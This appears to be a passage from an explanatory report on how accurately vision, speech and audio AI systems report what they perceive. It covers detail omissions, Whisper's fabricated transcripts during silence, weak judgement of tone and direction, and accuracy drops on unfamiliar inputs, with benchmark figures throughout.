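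The essential facts are deliberately coarse. For photographs of natural scenes, the instructions for writing them specify "car" rather than the model, and usually leave out colours. A second program reads each description and marks every item as right or wrong. The table gives the share marked right for five of the 25 models.

| Model | Essential facts | Error-prone details |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-2.0-Lite | 95.6% | 84.7% |
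| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.7% | 81.5% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 93.0% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 70.0% | 36.0% |

GPT-5.5 and Seed-2.0-Pro are almost equal on essential facts, but GPT-5.5 scores nine points lower on details. Users who care about details therefore can't choose a model by how well it describes the main subject.

Errors also add up over a whole description. If each model's errors on different details were independent, Seed-2.0-Lite would get all of the listed details right for about a third of the images, and GPT-5.5 would for about a tenth.

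Wei and colleagues drew the detail items from mistakes that models had made, which exaggerates the difference in scores between details and essential facts. The items also mix omissions with misreports and fabrications, so Seed-2.0-Lite's 15.3% error rate on them is not an omission rate.

The way the team built the checklists, by contrast, could understate omissions. Three models wrote and revised a reference description of each image, averaging 770 words, and human annotators checked it. The team discarded images on which the three models couldn't agree. A detail that all three models missed reached the checklist only if the annotators added it. The checklists are therefore most likely to leave out the details that models overlook most consistently, and the true omission rate for such details could be much higher.

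Asking for a longer description invites more fabrications, and the evidence that it helps is weak. Across images, description length had no clear relationship with score for Gemini 3.1 Pro and only a slight one for Kimi K2.6. This comparison could hide some benefit from length, because crowded images tend to need longer descriptions and also contain harder details.

Direct questions work better for omissions than for prior substitution. The AMBER and POPE results suggest that systems can report much of what their descriptions leave out when asked about it. But users have to know what to ask. Someone who hasn't noticed a frayed corner won't ask about it, and a general question like "Is anything unusual here?" again lets the system choose which details to mention.

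### Tools built to find one condition

In radiology, an *incidental finding* is something that a scan shows but that nobody ordered the scan to look for, such as a broken rib on a scan for lung nodules (small growths that may be cancerous). A program trained only to mark nodules cannot report the broken rib. Detecting the fracture improves its performance in training only if fractures help to predict nodules. Missing the fracture doesn't lower its score on the held-out test, because the test labels mark only nodules.

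A program can therefore earn an excellent score and still miss many findings. Suppose 1,000 scans contain 50 nodules and 40 other findings that need follow-up. A program that marks 47 nodules has a sensitivity of 94% for nodules, but it has reported only 52% of the 90 findings. An unmarked scan means only that the program found no nodule, so a clinic that treats unmarked scans as clean could miss all 40 other findings.

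A general-purpose system could in principle mention the rib, since it answers in words. Its published scores for locating findings don't show how often it would, because the instructions in those tests usually specify what to find. Measuring this requires scans on which radiologists have marked every important finding, and an instruction that mentions none of them. Until a clinic has tested its own system this way, someone still has to read the whole scan.

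## Which kinds of content do speech and audio systems report accurately?

Current audio systems report spoken words more accurately than anything else in a recording, much as vision systems do best with printed text. Audio systems are less reliable at identifying the speaker and tone of voice, and they often get the timing and direction of sounds wrong. Many speech recognisers also write fluent sentences when nobody is speaking.

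### Word error rate

Researchers usually score a transcript by its *word error rate*. They line it up with a correct transcript and count the substitutions (wrong words), deletions (missing words) and insertions (extra words):

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words spoken

Suppose a nurse dictates this 20-word message: "Please tell the pharmacist that Mrs Hall should not take the blue tablets with her other medicine on weekday mornings." A transcript that leaves out "not" has one deletion, so its word error rate is 1 ÷ 20 = 5%, but it reverses the instruction. A transcript with "a pharmacist", "medicines" and "morning" has three substitutions and a rate of 15%, but the instruction is still right.

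Asking a second model to compare a transcript with the recording is an unreliable way to catch missing words. In *HalluAudio*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 11 audio-language models whether a recording matched a transcript. The best of them, MiMo-Audio, correctly answered 91.2% of the questions about swapped words but only 72.7% of those about deleted words.

Word error rate can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors. If someone says "yes" and the transcript reads "yes, thank you very much", the four extra words give a rate of 400%.

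Current recognisers make few errors on clear English read aloud. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) measured a word error rate of 3.5% on such speech for Whisper large-v3, an open recogniser from OpenAI. The rate was 31.8% on recordings from Malaysia, where speakers often mix Malay, English, Mandarin and Tamil in one sentence.

The best audio-language models also handle spoken words well. In *Benchmarking LLMs on the Massive Sound Embedding Benchmark (MSEB)* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash answered questions about spoken passages almost as well from the recording (0.588 out of 1) as from a correct transcript (0.589). The smaller and older Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite showed a larger gap, scoring 0.477 from the recording and 0.561 from the transcript.

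### Names, numbers and different speakers

A speech recogniser can have a low word error rate and still get many names and numbers wrong, because they make up a small share of the words. Suppose a 1,000-word phone call contains 50 names and numbers. A recogniser that gets 15 of those wrong, along with 19 of the other 950 words, has a word error rate of 3.4%, although it misreports 30% of the names and numbers. Long numbers are especially likely to contain a mistake. If each digit has an independent 99% chance of being right, about one in ten 11-digit phone numbers will be wrong.

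The surrounding words also help less with content like numbers and rare names. They usually make clear whether a mumbled word was "the" or "a", but "fifteen" and "fifty" may both fit the sentence. A rare surname can sound like a common one, so a system is likely to replace it with the more common name, just as "cirto" became "grito" in the speech bubble.

Accuracy varies widely between languages. Zolkepli tested Whisper large-v3 on 20 clips in each of 58 languages and counted wrong characters instead of wrong words, since some languages don't put spaces between words. The character error rate was 7.5% for the typical language, but the average was 30.5% because a few languages had very high error rates. A version of Whisper that another group had tuned for Malay matched the original's 3.5% word error rate on English, but its character error rate for the typical language rose to 105%. A product's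 accuracy in English therefore doesn't predict its accuracy in the other languages it is advertised as supporting.

Accent and dialect also affect accuracy, but current figures are scarce. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which commercial recognisers did worse on African American English. The Malaysian result above doesn't isolate the effect of accent, because those speakers also switch languages. *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of seven recognisers on company earnings calls with speakers from 27 countries, but doesn't break the results down by accent. An organisation that serves people with a particular accent therefore has to measure the error rate on recordings of those people.

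Speech recognisers have been tested directly on people with aphasia, a language disorder, often caused by a stroke, that makes it harder to find and produce words. In *Automatic recognition and detection of aphasic natural speech* (2024), Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate of 38.4% for people with aphasia and 25.0% for older people without it. The study's own recogniser lowered these rates to 24.5% and 12.0%, but the gap between the groups stayed at about 13 points. Whisper's error rates for individual people with aphasia ranged from 5.1% to 102%, so the group average is a poor guide for any one speaker. The highest rates occurred when a recogniser skipped or invented long passages.

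### How silence becomes a sentence

A recogniser like Whisper has two parts. An encoder turns the sound into numbers, and a decoder writes the transcript one piece of text at a time, much as a language model does. At each step the decoder estimates

P(next piece of text | recording, text so far)

and usually picks the most probable option. One of the options is a marker that ends the transcript. When someone is speaking clearly, the recording largely determines the probabilities. When the recording contains only a hum, the probabilities depend mostly on what transcripts usually say.

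Suppose that, for a recording of an empty room, the decoder gives "Thank" a probability of 30% and the end marker 25%, with the rest spread over thousands of other options. It writes "Thank", after which "you" might have a probability of 95%, whatever the recording contains. The transcript reads "Thank you" and doesn't show that the end marker was almost as likely as "Thank".

Ordinary training data do little to prevent systems from inventing text when no one is speaking. Developers usually cut recordings down to the parts that contain speech, so the decoder is trained on very few examples whose correct transcript is empty. Zolkepli adds that developers train many newer recognisers on Whisper's transcripts. They first filter out Whisper's fabrications, which also removes the examples that could have taught the new system to output nothing.

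Koenecke and colleagues made it widely known that Whisper sometimes transcribes things nobody said. They cut recordings of interviews with 437 people, some with aphasia, into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each. In April and May 2023 they ran the segments through Whisper twice, then looked for transcripts that were longer than the true one and differed between the two runs. They checked these by hand and found fabricated phrases or sentences in 187 segments, or 1.4% of the total.

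That share is small, but the segments averaged ten seconds, so an hour of speech would contain about five fabrications at the same rate. The true rate was probably higher, because the method missed any fabrication that came out the same both times.

The fabrications were often fluent and sometimes alarming. After one speaker described a fire crew rescuing a father and a cat, Whisper added a sentence about a blood-soaked stroller. After a line about Cinderella dancing with the prince, it added "Thank you for watching!" Koenecke and colleagues classed 38% of the fabricated transcripts as harmful:

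- 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes.
- 13% contained invented names, relationships or health conditions.
- 8% imitated a video presenter, thanked viewers or gave website addresses.

Some transcripts fell into more than one group.

Fabrications appeared in 1.7% of segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from other speakers. Pauses may explain the difference, since 41% of the average recording from a person with aphasia contained no voice, compared with 15% for other speakers. The study did not detect a difference between African American and white speakers, but it included only 27 African American participants. Its results are consistent with African American speakers having anywhere from about a third to just over twice the odds of a fabrication that white speakers had.

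When Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 segments in December 2023, after an update to Whisper, only 12 still produced fabrications. Recognisers from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI produced none on the same segments, and the team concluded that the problem was then specific to OpenAI. This comparison favoured the other companies because the team had chosen segments on which Whisper failed, and so would have missed any fabrications the other recognisers produced on different segments.

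### Fabrications in newer recognisers

Later tests show that other companies' recognisers also fabricate text. For HALAS, Barański and colleagues ran seven recognisers on the earnings calls and selected 3,611 short clips, mostly ones on which the systems disagreed strongly. Two people listened to each clip and marked any words with no counterpart in the audio, and a third settled disagreements. CrisperWhisper, a modified Whisper, fabricated text in 21.4% of the clips, Whisper large-v3 in 23.8%, and Nvidia's Canary-1B and Parakeet in about 34% each. These rates are far higher than in ordinary use because the team chose difficult clips.

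Some fabrications occurred even in transcripts with a word error rate of only 6.25%, or one wrong word in 16. Many were harmless fillers such as "okay", but a language model judged more than a quarter of each recogniser's fabrications to be severe, meaning that they contradicted or changed what the speaker had said.

Programs that look for fabrications in transcripts miss many of them. The best detector Barański and colleagues tested used numbers from inside Whisper. It caught 58.5% of the transcripts with fabrications, and 53.9% of the transcripts it flagged contained one. Two general-purpose language models did worse overall, even though they were given the correct transcript.

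Word error rate can't be calculated for recordings with no speech, because the correct transcript is empty and the calculation would divide by zero. Researchers instead report the share of clips for which a recogniser writes anything. In Zolkepli's tests, Whisper large-v3 wrote words for 61.9% of clips of a quiet room, 97.0% of music clips and 89.9% of clips of other sounds. The 61.9% figure comes from only 42 clips, so its margin of error is about 15 points by the normal approximation.

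Other studies of Whisper give different hallucination rates. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) measured 86.9%. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) found 40.3%, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). The rate depends on the type and length of the sounds and on the settings. Zolkepli switched off the step in which Whisper retries a doubtful transcript. He counted only transcripts that contained words, and including those with just a full stop would have raised his rate for the quiet room to 100%.

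Some newer recognisers write text for noise less often, although they were tested on different sounds. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2% of noise recordings, and FunASR did so for 29.3%. The paper describes these systems as fine-tuned, so the released versions may behave differently.

Training a recogniser to output nothing when there is no speech can make it omit real speech. One Malay version of Whisper, trained partly on recordings without speech, wrote words for only 9.3% of Zolkepli's clips of non-speech sounds. But it recovered only 41.1% of short phrases spoken by a person or a synthetic voice, compared with 69.8% for the ordinary Whisper large-v3. Vision systems face the same trade-off between fabrications and omissions.

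Zolkepli reduced both errors by training on clips without speech and clips in which phrases that Whisper often fabricates, such as "thank you for watching", were spoken aloud. His best version wrote words for 2.4% of quiet-room clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases, but it still wrote words for 47.8% of real recordings without a voice. Zolkepli works for a company, Scicom, and independent tests would make the result more convincing.

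Users of other recognisers can first run a *voice activity detector*, a program that finds the parts of a recording with speech, and transcribe only those. This removes many fabrications, but if the detector misses a quiet speaker, the transcript will omit that speech. The risk of fabrication also depends on the type of recording. Zolkepli searched existing collections for clips whose transcripts had words where there was no speech, or long runs of repetition. He found these problems in 54.7% of noisy YouTube clips, 2.9% of meeting recordings and 0.05% of recordings from a parliament.

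Audio-language models can invent speech too, especially when a question implies there is some. Zhao and colleagues played noise to the models and asked what the speaker said. Llama-Omni2 gave an acceptable answer 99.9% of the time, and GPT-4o-Audio did so 6.0% of the time. These models date from 2025 or earlier. In *MECAT* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro correctly reported no speech in two clips for which smaller models invented sentences. Two clips are too few to estimate a rate.

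### Who is speaking, and in what tone

An audio-language model can seem to understand tone while relying only on the words. If someone says "I'm so happy", a model can answer "happy" without using the sound of the voice. In *Beyond the Transcript*, Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026) measured how often this happens. They tested 20 models on 92 tasks from existing benchmarks, using both the original recordings and versions in which a synthetic voice read out the transcript. These versions kept the words and replaced everything else.

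The table shows the share of correct answers for the three main groups of tasks. Each synthetic-voice figure is the score on the original recording minus the published gain.

| What the question is about | Gemini 3.1 Pro, original | Gemini 3.1 Pro, synthetic voice | 19 open models, original | 19 open models, synthetic voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 90.2% | about the same | 76.9% | about the same |
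| Speaker, emotion or surroundings | 75.3% | 47.6% | 46.7% | 36.9% |
| Stress, intonation or differences between parts | 75.4% | 49.0% | 33.5% | 30.4% |

Gemini used the original sound far more than the open models did. On stress and intonation, hearing the original voice raised the open models' average score by only 3.1 points. Even for Gemini, nearly half of the answers about speakers and emotions would have been right without the original voice, some of them by guessing. A correct report of emotion is therefore weak evidence that the model used the speaker's tone of voice.

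Audio models are likely to misjudge emotion when words and tone disagree, as in sarcasm. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on speech whose words and voice suggested different emotions. The models relied mainly on the words, and when the words were neutral they tended to answer "neutral" whatever the voice expressed. A call centre that uses such a model to find angry customers would probably miss those who sound furious but use polite words.

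These systems can also fail to recognize simple changes in a voice. For *VocalGrad* (2026), Ryu and Yanaka altered short recordings of speech so that one property, such as volume, pitch or background noise, rose or fell. People correctly identified the direction of the change 94.4% of the time, and 100% of the time for volume. None of the five models tested, which included Gemini 3 Flash, averaged more than 51.8%, and guessing would score 50%. Replacing the speech with a plain tone helped a little, but no model reached 70% on any property. The study did not include Gemini 3.1 Pro, which may do better.

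The models often fail to use information they contain. Peng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of an open model, Gemma-4 12B. A classifier trained on an early layer could tell which of two parts of a recording had the higher pitch 97.9% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 49.4% of the time. Similarly, for altered pictures of animals with extra legs, the encoder's output contained the extra legs but the answer left them out.

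Further training closed much of this gap. After Peng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on questions about voices and sounds, its score on stress and intonation rose from 34.0% to 78.4%, slightly above Gemini's, while its score on words barely changed. The training questions used the same formats as many of the test tasks, which may account for part of the gain. But the size of the gain suggests that current models are weak at tone largely because they were trained to report little besides words.

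Some audio models are unreliable about who spoke. Zhao and colleagues asked models what the woman said in recordings with no woman, and what the man said in recordings with no man. GPT-4o-Audio answered acceptably 3.5% of the time and Kimi-Audio 82.6%. A user who asks "What did the woman say?" may get a man's words attributed to a woman who wasn't there. Asking first how many people are speaking avoids suggesting the answer, but the count may also be wrong. In *PlanRAG-Audio* (2026), a Gemini model counted the speakers in long recordings correctly only 14.2% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 69.4% when other software labeled the speakers and the times they spoke, so the model only had to count the different labels.

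### Sounds other than speech

For sounds other than speech, models are best at reporting whether a sound is present, but some achieve this by nearly always answering yes. Zhao and colleagues asked models about sounds that were in a recording and about randomly chosen sounds that were not.

| Model | Correct when the sound is present | Correct when the sound is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 88.0% | 98.2% |
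| Step-Audio-2 | 99.2% | 62.7% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 95.4% | 39.8% |
| Kimi-Audio | 93.6% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.1% | 78.2% |

A model that answered yes 93.6% of the time regardless of the recording would get the same two scores as Kimi-Audio. Gemini 2.5 Flash often refused to answer, and refusals counted as errors, so its 10.1% doesn't mean that it reported most sounds as absent.

False alarms matter most when a sound is rare, as with rare objects in pictures. Suppose a security system listens for breaking glass, which occurs in 1% of its recordings. If all the errors on absent sounds are false alarms, about 33% of Qwen2.5-Omni's reports of breaking glass would be right, compared with 3% of Step-Audio-2's. This test chose the absent sounds at random, so absent sounds that fit the scene could cause more false alarms.

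Audio systems usually report number and order less accurately than presence. *TRACE* (2026) found presence the easiest for the models it tested, followed by counting and then order. Qwen3-Omni answered 91% of the counting questions correctly, while the next best model answered 65% correctly. Counting accuracy can be lower for other kinds of sound. When Zhao and colleagues asked how many different drum strokes a recording contained, GPT-4o-Audio was right 21.3% of the time.

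Some systems are worse at reporting when events happened in longer recordings. In *LongAudioSpan* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro described more than 54% of events correctly in the medium and long recordings but placed fewer than 10% at the right time. Gemini 3.1 Pro's timing accuracy stayed steady on medium recordings but dropped sharply on the longest. Gemini 3 Flash did not get worse with length. A summary of a three-hour meeting may therefore be right that someone raised an objection but wrong about when, so it is safer to check the recording before quoting the summary.

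*MMAU-Pro* (Kumar, Sedláček and colleagues, 2025) provides human scores for several kinds of sound. Its questions also require reasoning, so the scores don't measure perception alone.

| Kind of question | Gemini 2.5 Flash | People | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 73.4% | 82.3% | 29.4% |
| Music | 64.9% | 70.5% | 26.1% |
| Other sounds | 51.9% | 78.2% | 28.3% |
| Direction and surroundings | 36.3% | 88.2% | 21.2% |
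| Comparing several recordings | 21.2% | 79.8% | 25.2% |

Some models got many of these questions right without the recording. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the sound with noise, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's score fell from 52.2% to 30.6%, but Audio Flamingo 3's fell only from 51.7% to 47.2%. The researchers take the drops as evidence that all the models use the audio, but the evidence is thin for Audio Flamingo 3 because its score fell by less than five points.

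Newer models can beat people on a benchmark's overall score while still doing worse on the listening part. In *RAIL* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 76.8 overall and people scored 63.3, but the overall score also covers memory and reasoning. People did better than every model on auditory processing.

### Direction

Audio systems differ most from vision systems in how well they report direction. The best vision system matches people at describing positions in a flat picture, but audio-language models are far worse than people at telling where a sound comes from. This is often because of the input the model receives. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly earlier and louder than the right, and a recording with two or more channels can keep those differences. Many systems merge the channels into one before the model receives them, which removes the differences. *STAR-Bench* (2025)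 identifies this merging as a major obstacle to reporting where sounds are.

Merging audio channels into one removes information about direction that longer reasoning can't restore. In *Any Channel Count, One Token Stream* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro received a single channel and correctly answered 23.3% of 60 questions about relative direction, while SpheraAudio, a model designed to take any number of channels, correctly answered 63.3%. The gap was much smaller for counting sound sources (62.8% for Gemini and 69.8% for SpheraAudio), because a single channel still shows that a dog and a car are different sounds. Anyone who needs to know where a shout came from should check that both the recorder and the model keep the channels separate, since a model that receives only one can still answer "from the left" without good evidence.

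## What happens to accuracy when inputs differ from the training data?

Accuracy usually falls when inputs differ from the training data, but the size of the drop depends on how they differ. One wildlife classifier named the species correctly in 97% of new pictures from sites in its training data, but in 36% of pictures from a project outside that data. By contrast, severely darkening a picture lowers the accuracy of current open vision-language models by less than two percentage points on a common test.

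### What can change

Sometimes only the conditions are different. Fog, a low-quality sensor or an odd camera angle changes how a deer looks, but "deer" is still the right label. Funke and colleagues trained a network to spot closed outlines, and it failed when the lines changed width or colour, even though the outlines were still closed.

An input can also belong to a category that the training data lacked, like the escaped canary photographed with a garden-bird app.

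The relation between a cue and a label can change too. A network learns roughly P(label | cue), the probability of each label given some feature of the input, and that probability may differ outside the training data. Grote and colleagues give the example of COVID-19, where many early symptoms lost their predictive value as the virus mutated. A diagnostic program trained on the first patients would have become less accurate even if it detected every symptom correctly.

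The correct label for something can also change while its appearance stays the same. *Is conservation AI ready?* (Paez Salamanca, 2026) describes a wildlife survey in Colombia in which a porcupine received a name that had been outdated since 2025, when biologists described it as a separate species, *Coendou vossi*.

Using a system can change the inputs it receives, an effect Grote and colleagues call *performativity*. If a shop's camera flags people with large bags, thieves may switch to small ones, which makes bag size a less reliable sign of theft.

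### How a background becomes a shortcut

A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the right label in the training data but fails in other settings. Grote and colleagues mention networks that classify diseases partly from annotations in the margins of medical images. The background is the usual shortcut when networks classify images of animals.

Suppose a network is trained to tell deer from pronghorn, a grazing animal of the American plains, using equal numbers of pictures of each. In the training pictures, 95% of the deer stand in forest and 95% of the pronghorn stand in grassland. A network that classified the pictures by vegetation alone would be right 95% of the time, including on held-out pictures from the same places. At a new site where both species live in grassland, it would label every animal a pronghorn.

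A network that also looks at the animal can still make this mistake. Say that a blurry body shape is four times as likely to come from a deer as from a pronghorn. A forest background is 19 times as likely with a deer (95 ÷ 5), and grassland is 19 times as likely with a pronghorn. If the two cues are otherwise unrelated, their odds multiply:

- In forest, the odds of a deer are 4 × 19 = 76 to 1, a probability of 98.7%.
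- In grassland, they are 4 ÷ 19 = 0.21 to 1, a probability of 17%.

The network therefore calls the deer in grassland a pronghorn, although its body looks more like a deer's. That is the best answer given the training pictures, so training longer on the same pictures won't correct it, but adding pictures from more sites can. If each species appeared equally often against each background, the background's factor of 19 would fall to 1, and the network would classify the animal by its body shape.

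*Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier research in which image classifiers could still label some pictures correctly from the background alone after the main object was removed.

Wildlife cameras make the problem worse because each one photographs the same scene repeatedly. For *Improving the accessibility and transferability of machine learning algorithms* (2020), Tabak, Norouzzadeh and colleagues trained one network to identify 58 species or groups of species and another to detect only whether a picture contained an animal. They used about three million pictures from 18 studies in ten US states. They held out a random tenth of this collection, so many of the held-out pictures must have had nearly the same backgrounds as training pictures.

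| Test pictures | Naming the species | Animal or empty |
|---|---|---|
| Held out from the same 18 studies | 96.8% | 97.3% |
| Saskatchewan, Canada | 91.3% | – |
| Caltech Camera Traps, US | 56.2% | – |
| ENA24, US | 50.7% | – |
| Missouri, US | 36.3% | – |
| Serengeti, Tanzania | – | 94.1% |
| Wellington, New Zealand | – | 93.9% |
| Karoo, South Africa | – | 90.6% |

Tabak and colleagues suspect that the backgrounds caused the drop, and their results fit that explanation. They also found that accuracy at new sites rose with the number of studies in the training data. But new sites also differ in their cameras and mix of species, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the drop came from backgrounds. Pasting the same animals onto different backgrounds would test this more directly.

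A score below guessing is better evidence than a smaller drop that a cue has become misleading. In *Towards Foundation Models for 3D Vision* (2024), researchers trained three networks to report how a camera had moved between two pictures. The networks were right 61% to 68% of the time on normal pictures but only 35% to 42% of the time on flipped ones, which was worse than guessing. If flipping had only removed the cues, the networks would have scored about the same as guessing, so their scores suggest that the cues still affected the answers but now led to wrong ones.

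### The classic experiments

The mildest change is a new test set made in the same way as the old one. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) repeated the process used to build ImageNet, taking pictures uploaded to Flickr at around the same time as the originals and giving online workers the same instructions for checking them. The study then tested existing classifiers on 10,000 of the new pictures.

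Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best classifier dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, the oldest neural network in the test, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0%. These drops are too large to be due to chance, because the margin of error for 10,000 pictures is about one point.

Recht and colleagues think the best classifier scored more than ten points lower on the new pictures because those pictures were unintentionally a little harder than the old ones. When the researchers kept only the easiest candidates, scores returned almost to their original level. The results don't fit another explanation, that years of tuning on the old test set had inflated the original scores. Later classifiers had the most opportunity to benefit from that tuning, so their improvement over earlier ones should have been smaller on the new pictures than on the old, but it was slightly larger.

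Alcorn and colleagues made much larger changes. They used detailed 3D computer models of 20 vehicles and 10 street objects, such as a school bus and a traffic light, to produce pictures from any angle. The Inception-v3 network classified 83.2% of the ordinary views correctly. When the team turned and moved the objects at random, the network's median accuracy across the 30 objects was 3.09%. The often quoted finding that networks misclassify 97% of poses comes from this result.

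The random poses behind the 97% figure also varied the object's distance from the camera. The network's correct answers were mostly for close objects, so small apparent size probably accounts for many of the failures. Turning an object by as little as 8 to 10 degrees could also change a right answer into a wrong one. Training on the misclassified poses did little to improve accuracy on other 3D models of the same kinds of object, so the network hadn't learned a general rule for recognizing rotated objects.

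Two other tests from 2019 further separated the causes of lower accuracy. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur, weather effects and other damage to ImageNet pictures at several levels of severity. ObjectNet varies the viewpoint and background of objects, which makes it harder for a classifier to rely on an object's usual setting.

### How newer models cope with odd angles and damaged pictures

By 2024, at least one vision-language model could recognize objects in unusual poses nearly as well as people. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) showed people and models pictures of 51 objects, upright and rotated, with two possible names for each. People chose the right name for 98.9% of the pictures of rotated objects, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did so for 97.7%. With only 96 such pictures, that difference is too small to be meaningful.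 The best of five networks without a language model scored 70.1%, where guessing would score 50%. GPT-4 and Claude models did much worse on rotated objects than on upright ones.

The team had chosen nearly half of the rotated pictures because another network, EfficientNet, got them wrong. On the other half, the best network without a language model scored 82%, still well below people. The test is also easier than naming an object freely, because someone who can't identify an overturned chair may still choose "chair" when given only two options.

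People needed time to recognize rotated objects well. When the picture disappeared after 40 or 150 milliseconds, their accuracy fell towards that of the networks. People seem to do extra processing for unusual views, which a network that makes one fixed pass through the picture can't do. This experiment doesn't show whether reasoning for longer would help a vision-language model in the same way.

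*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026), a broader and more recent test on damaged pictures, altered pictures in 49 ways, most of them at three strengths, and tested 11 open models. The table shows how much accuracy nine of those models lost on 869 questions from MMBench, a general benchmark of questions about pictures. The nine models scored 85% to 91% on the unaltered pictures.

| Change to the picture | Points lost |
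|---|---|
| Severe darkening | 1.6 |
| Removing the colour | 3.2 |
| Mirroring left to right | 6.9 |
| Mild "glass" blur, which scrambles fine detail | 8.1 |
| Inverting the colours | 10.1 |
| Turning upside down | 10.3 |
| Each model's worst change, typically heavy resampling | 26.3–33.9 |

How bad a picture looks to a person is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy a model will lose. Saxena and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the cause is the way these models divide a picture into small squares before interpreting it. Bending or resampling a picture shifts edges within and between squares, while darkening leaves them in place.

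Some of the accuracy lost to mirroring and colour inversion may not come from mistakes, because the team kept the original questions and answers. If a question asks what is to the left of the door, mirroring the picture changes the right answer, and a model that answers correctly from the new picture is marked wrong. The same is true of questions about colour when the colours are inverted. Blur and resampling don't change the right answer.

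Depending on the model, between 64% and 91% of the mild alterations lowered accuracy by at most one point. But resampling can be very damaging, so anyone who resizes pictures before sending them to a model would do well to compare its answers on the resized and original copies.

A small drop can also mean that a model was hardly using the picture. Removing the images from MMBench lowered the models' accuracy by 46.7 points on average. Removing them from MMMU-Pro, a harder benchmark that relies more on reasoning, lowered it by only 11.9 points, so damaging the pictures could reduce accuracy much less there. One small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, did slightly better on average with altered pictures than with the originals, which is a sign that it relied little on them, not that it was robust.

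The models in this test have at most 30 billion weights. Leading commercial systems may perform better, but their scores on ordinary pictures can't show that.

### How newer models cope with rarely photographed species

New and rare categories are still a serious weakness. Paez Salamanca tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 10,000 photographs of vertebrate species found in Colombia, from the nature-recording site iNaturalist. The sample was deliberately spread over many species, so it contained far more obscure animals than a typical visitor would photograph.

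| Group | Exact species correct |
|---|---|
| Reptiles | 18.9% |
| Mammals | 17.2% |
| Birds | 4.5% |
| Fishes | 4.0% |
| Amphibians | 2.6% |
| All | 9.5% |

Accuracy was higher for species with more photographs on iNaturalist and, in several groups, lower for recently described species. Claude and Gemini models showed similar patterns. The models had to name a species for every picture, and would make fewer false statements if they were free to answer "some kind of tree frog".

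The paper's headline estimates for rarely photographed species are harder to accept. The estimate for mammals with some of the lowest photograph counts is 41.0% accuracy, although the average for all mammals was 17.2%. The estimates for birds, fishes and amphibians are also above those groups' averages. If accuracy rises with the number of photographs, the least photographed species should score below average. The estimates give more weight to answers that the model marked as confident, but there were too few of these for the weighting to explain the gap. The raw scores in the table are safer to use.

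### The dispute over scale

Some researchers expect larger models and broader training data to solve most of these problems. Their best evidence is a pattern known as "accuracy on the line", in which accuracy on unfamiliar data rises in step with accuracy on familiar data. For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues found that

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

with both accuracies in percent. Each point gained on the old test was worth about 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking of the classifiers barely changed. On this view, developers don't need a special method for unfamiliar inputs, because ordinary progress will carry over.

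The results from Saxena and colleagues partly fit this pattern. Qwen3-VL-30B makes 63% as many errors as Gemma-3-12B on MMBench's unaltered pictures and, on average, 63% as many on the altered ones, so its advantage carried over almost exactly.

Broader training data also leaves fewer inputs unfamiliar. ImageNet may not include a picture of an overturned bus, but a training set drawn from much of the internet probably does. That may be why Gemini did so well on unusual poses, although GPT-4 and Claude were also trained broadly and did less well. Tabak and colleagues got higher accuracy by adding camera sites, which supports the same argument on a smaller scale.

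However, when extrapolated, the formula predicts that even a classifier that scored 100% on the old ImageNet test would score 90.8% on the new one. The new pictures also came from the same website as the old ones and had the same kinds of labels, so a steady relation between scores on the two tests doesn't guarantee a similar relation between scores on stock photographs and on nighttime wildlife camera images.

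Models with similar accuracy on clean pictures can fail at different rates on altered ones. InternVL3.5-8B scored 89.1% on MMBench's unaltered pictures and Qwen3-VL-4B scored 88.4%. But InternVL lost more than a tenth of its accuracy under 8.3% of the alterations, while the smaller Qwen model did so under 3.8%. Size didn't predict this rate either, since it was also 3.8% for the 30-billion-weight Qwen model.

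Critics also question whether the unfamiliar test pictures are really unfamiliar. Developers of large models collect training data from the internet, where many test sets are public. Suppose that a model is 70% accurate on new pictures, but has seen a fifth of the test pictures with their answers and gets all of those right. Its score will be

0.20 × 100% + 0.80 × 70% = 76%

and outsiders who can't inspect the training data have no way to correct for the extra six points. Ollikka and colleagues made their own pictures, which reduces this risk, but they also published them. On the other hand, having pictures online is clearly not enough to make a model accurate. The iNaturalist photographs were public together with their species names, and GPT-5.2 still named fewer than one in ten correctly.

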